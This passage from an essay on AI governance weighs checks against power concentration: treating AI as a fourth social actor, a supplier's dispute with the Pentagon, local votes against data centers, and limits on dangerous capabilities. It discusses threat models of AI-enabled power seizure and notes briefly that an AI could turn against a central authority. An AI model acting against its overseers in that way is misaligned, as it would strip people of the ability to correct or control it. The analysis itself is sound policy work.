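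A refusal built into software takes effect immediately, while a court case or a legislative inquiry can take months. But using several suppliers and several commanders duplicates work and slows decisions, which generals will resist most when war seems near. Davidson and colleagues admit that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards on the way to seizing power. They argue, however, that one person can't remove them all alone, and that a leader who never sees an easy opportunity may never try.

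*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes that the law treat some advanced AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises, because these systems already screen job applicants, decide on loans and steer what people read. This status is based on what the systems do and doesn't make them persons. Each actor can hold five kinds of power (economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical), and the proposal would spread authority over many centers, as a federal system does, so that the four actors check one another.

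The scheme helps identify shifts in power that no single law covers. If a government lets one company's AI decide who gets welfare benefits, and most citizens get their news through that company's assistant, the company gains both authoritative and narrative power, although nobody voted to give it either. The rules on judicial review are still written for decisions made by human officials who can give reasons for them.

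But a check requires someone who can refuse or punish, and an AI system that its owner can retrain is not a separate party in that sense. Treating it as a separate party could even help the owner, who could blame the system for decisions that served the company. The three authors also limit their proposal to liberal democracies with market economies, so it offers little guidance on China, which has the strongest AI outside the United States.

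### A supplier against an army

Firms can refuse to supply an agent that tries to dominate others, and this can work within a day if the customer runs on the firm's computers. Anthropic tried a mild version in a dispute over autonomous weapons and surveillance, which led the Pentagon to label the company a supply-chain risk. In September 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the label by two votes to one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. A month before the appeals ruling, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear its case.

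The government can easily be seen as the would-be dominant here. It wanted no limits on its use of a powerful tool, including against its own citizens, and it punished a supplier for asking for some. Anthropic then looks like the campmate who objects first and suffers for it.

The government's supporters can argue instead that the Pentagon was the leveler, and that it stopped an upstart, Anthropic, before the army had become dependent on it. They can say that voters elected the government, not Anthropic, and that a company able to alter the software its country's army relies on would have more power over national defense than any private supplier should have.

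Davidson and colleagues' advice supports part of each story. They want terms of service that a government customer can't remove on its own, which is roughly what Anthropic sought, and they want armies to buy from several suppliers so that no one company can coerce them. If Anthropic won completely, the military could still buy AI for the two disputed uses from someone else. If the government won completely, it could punish any supplier that asked for limits, and only the law and its own restraint would keep it from those uses. The second outcome leaves more power unchecked, as long as other capable suppliers exist. If Anthropic were the only one, it could veto the state's use of AI for those purposes.

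Washington and Anthropic may not have looked like opponents to a hospital in Germany or Japan. When Washington ordered the cutoff in June, Anthropic carried it out, and foreign users could do nothing about either decision.

### Voters and data centers

Citizens can sanction AI firms without expertise in AI, because data centers need local land, water and electricity. In November 2026, local voters in 10 US states decided 41 measures to restrict data centers, by CNBC's count, and sided against the industry in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only win came in Harwood, North Dakota. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026) reports that opponents complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution.

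These votes avoided the free-rider problem. Residents who keep a data center out get cleaner air or lower bills whether or not other towns do the same, so they don't have to wait for the rest of the country. The town gives up some tax revenue and jobs, but the ballot is secret and a company can't easily punish voters, so voting is as safe for them as mocking a hunter's meat is for foragers.

The weakness is that the voters were opposing a nuisance, and a company that wanted to dominate the country might avoid causing one by building quietly, paying for its own power plant and pleasing the neighbors. It also needs only a few towns to agree, so if twenty have suitable land and nineteen refuse, it can still build in the twentieth. Ballots also come on fixed dates, often too late to stop a project already under way.

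Local votes against new data centers might even protect the largest owners of computing power. A company normally has to keep buying chips to hold its share, because the world's total is growing fast. If voters stopped new construction nearly everywhere, the company would keep its share without buying more, and newcomers would have nowhere to put their chips. Restrictions would check concentration better if they applied to the biggest owners first, but a town council can't easily find out who those are or write such a rule for the whole country.

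### Who should have the weapons?

Foragers stayed roughly equal partly because every man was armed, which also made their quarrels deadly. A band could survive these quarrels because an arrow usually kills only one person. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that if AI systems skilled at hacking and virology spread widely, far more people could cause a catastrophe.

The risk that someone uses a weapon grows with the number of people who have it, even when nearly all of them are harmless. Suppose five organizations have an AI that can design a deadly virus, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of using it that way in a given year. The chance that at least one does is about 0.5 percent. If a million people have the AI and each has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance, the chance that at least one does is about 63 percent. This calculation leaves out the help that wide access would give people who make vaccines or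 repair software, but a defense against a new virus may take much longer to build than the virus.

A small coalition can be enough to check a would-be dominant, though. In the earlier example, seven small actors could beat a much larger one if they united. A country could therefore limit the most dangerous abilities to a few organizations that watch each other, and let everyone use AI that helps people earn a living, read contracts or check what officials do. Open-weight models make this restriction hard to maintain, because once someone publishes a model with a dangerous ability, nobody can recall it.

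The few who keep the weapons may then collude against everyone else. In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, a winning coalition removes even harmless members if it gains by doing so. Two superpowers that agreed to sabotage any superintelligence project except a joint one would check each other's power but rule everyone else. Wildeford and Delaney note that MAIM would lock in today's balance of power, which Americans may dislike because they might otherwise have won the race. Brazil or Nigeria might object that they had no say in it.

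A forager coalition also disbanded when the quarrel ended. Large societies do most of their leveling through standing institutions, whose staff, budgets and legal powers outlast each quarrel and can be taken over. A president who moves the officials who test AI into his own office gains control of their work, and Congress has set up no rival body. Having several institutions makes capture harder. Two courts disagreed about Anthropic, for example, so a government that persuades one may still lose in the other. But using several institutions also takes longer, and someone seeking dominance whose strength doubles every month can gain more from a lawsuit's half-year delay than from winning the case.

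These difficulties lend some support to the case for a single strong authority. A single AI project would have no rivals, so it could stop for a year to fix a safety problem without falling behind. It could keep dangerous models away from terrorists, and nobody would have to persuade rival states to act together. Rendall and colleagues, who oppose such an authority, agree that racing encourages governments and companies to neglect safety. Powers and Lehmann's model also supports the case, since a leader greatly improved a group's chance of succeeding at a shared task.

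But in that model leaders kept more for themselves as leaving grew harder, and nobody could leave an authority that covered the world. If it made a serious mistake, or if its AI turned against it, no outsider would be strong enough to help. Davidson and colleagues accept a central project only if it is necessary to reduce other risks and has safeguards against a coup. It would also be dangerous for a country to try to build the only project, because its rivals have threatened to sabotage such a bid for dominance.

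States might get some of the benefits of a single authority by agreeing on a single rule. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The Coalition* (2025) proposes an international agreement to halt the advance of AI until people can develop superintelligence safely. It compares the signatories to former enemies who formed a military alliance against an urgent common threat. The members would be guarding against a technology, so a rival government could join without admitting that it had been the danger. They would still need a way to inspect each other's data centers and punish members that cheated, and the strongest members would probably do most of the punishing.
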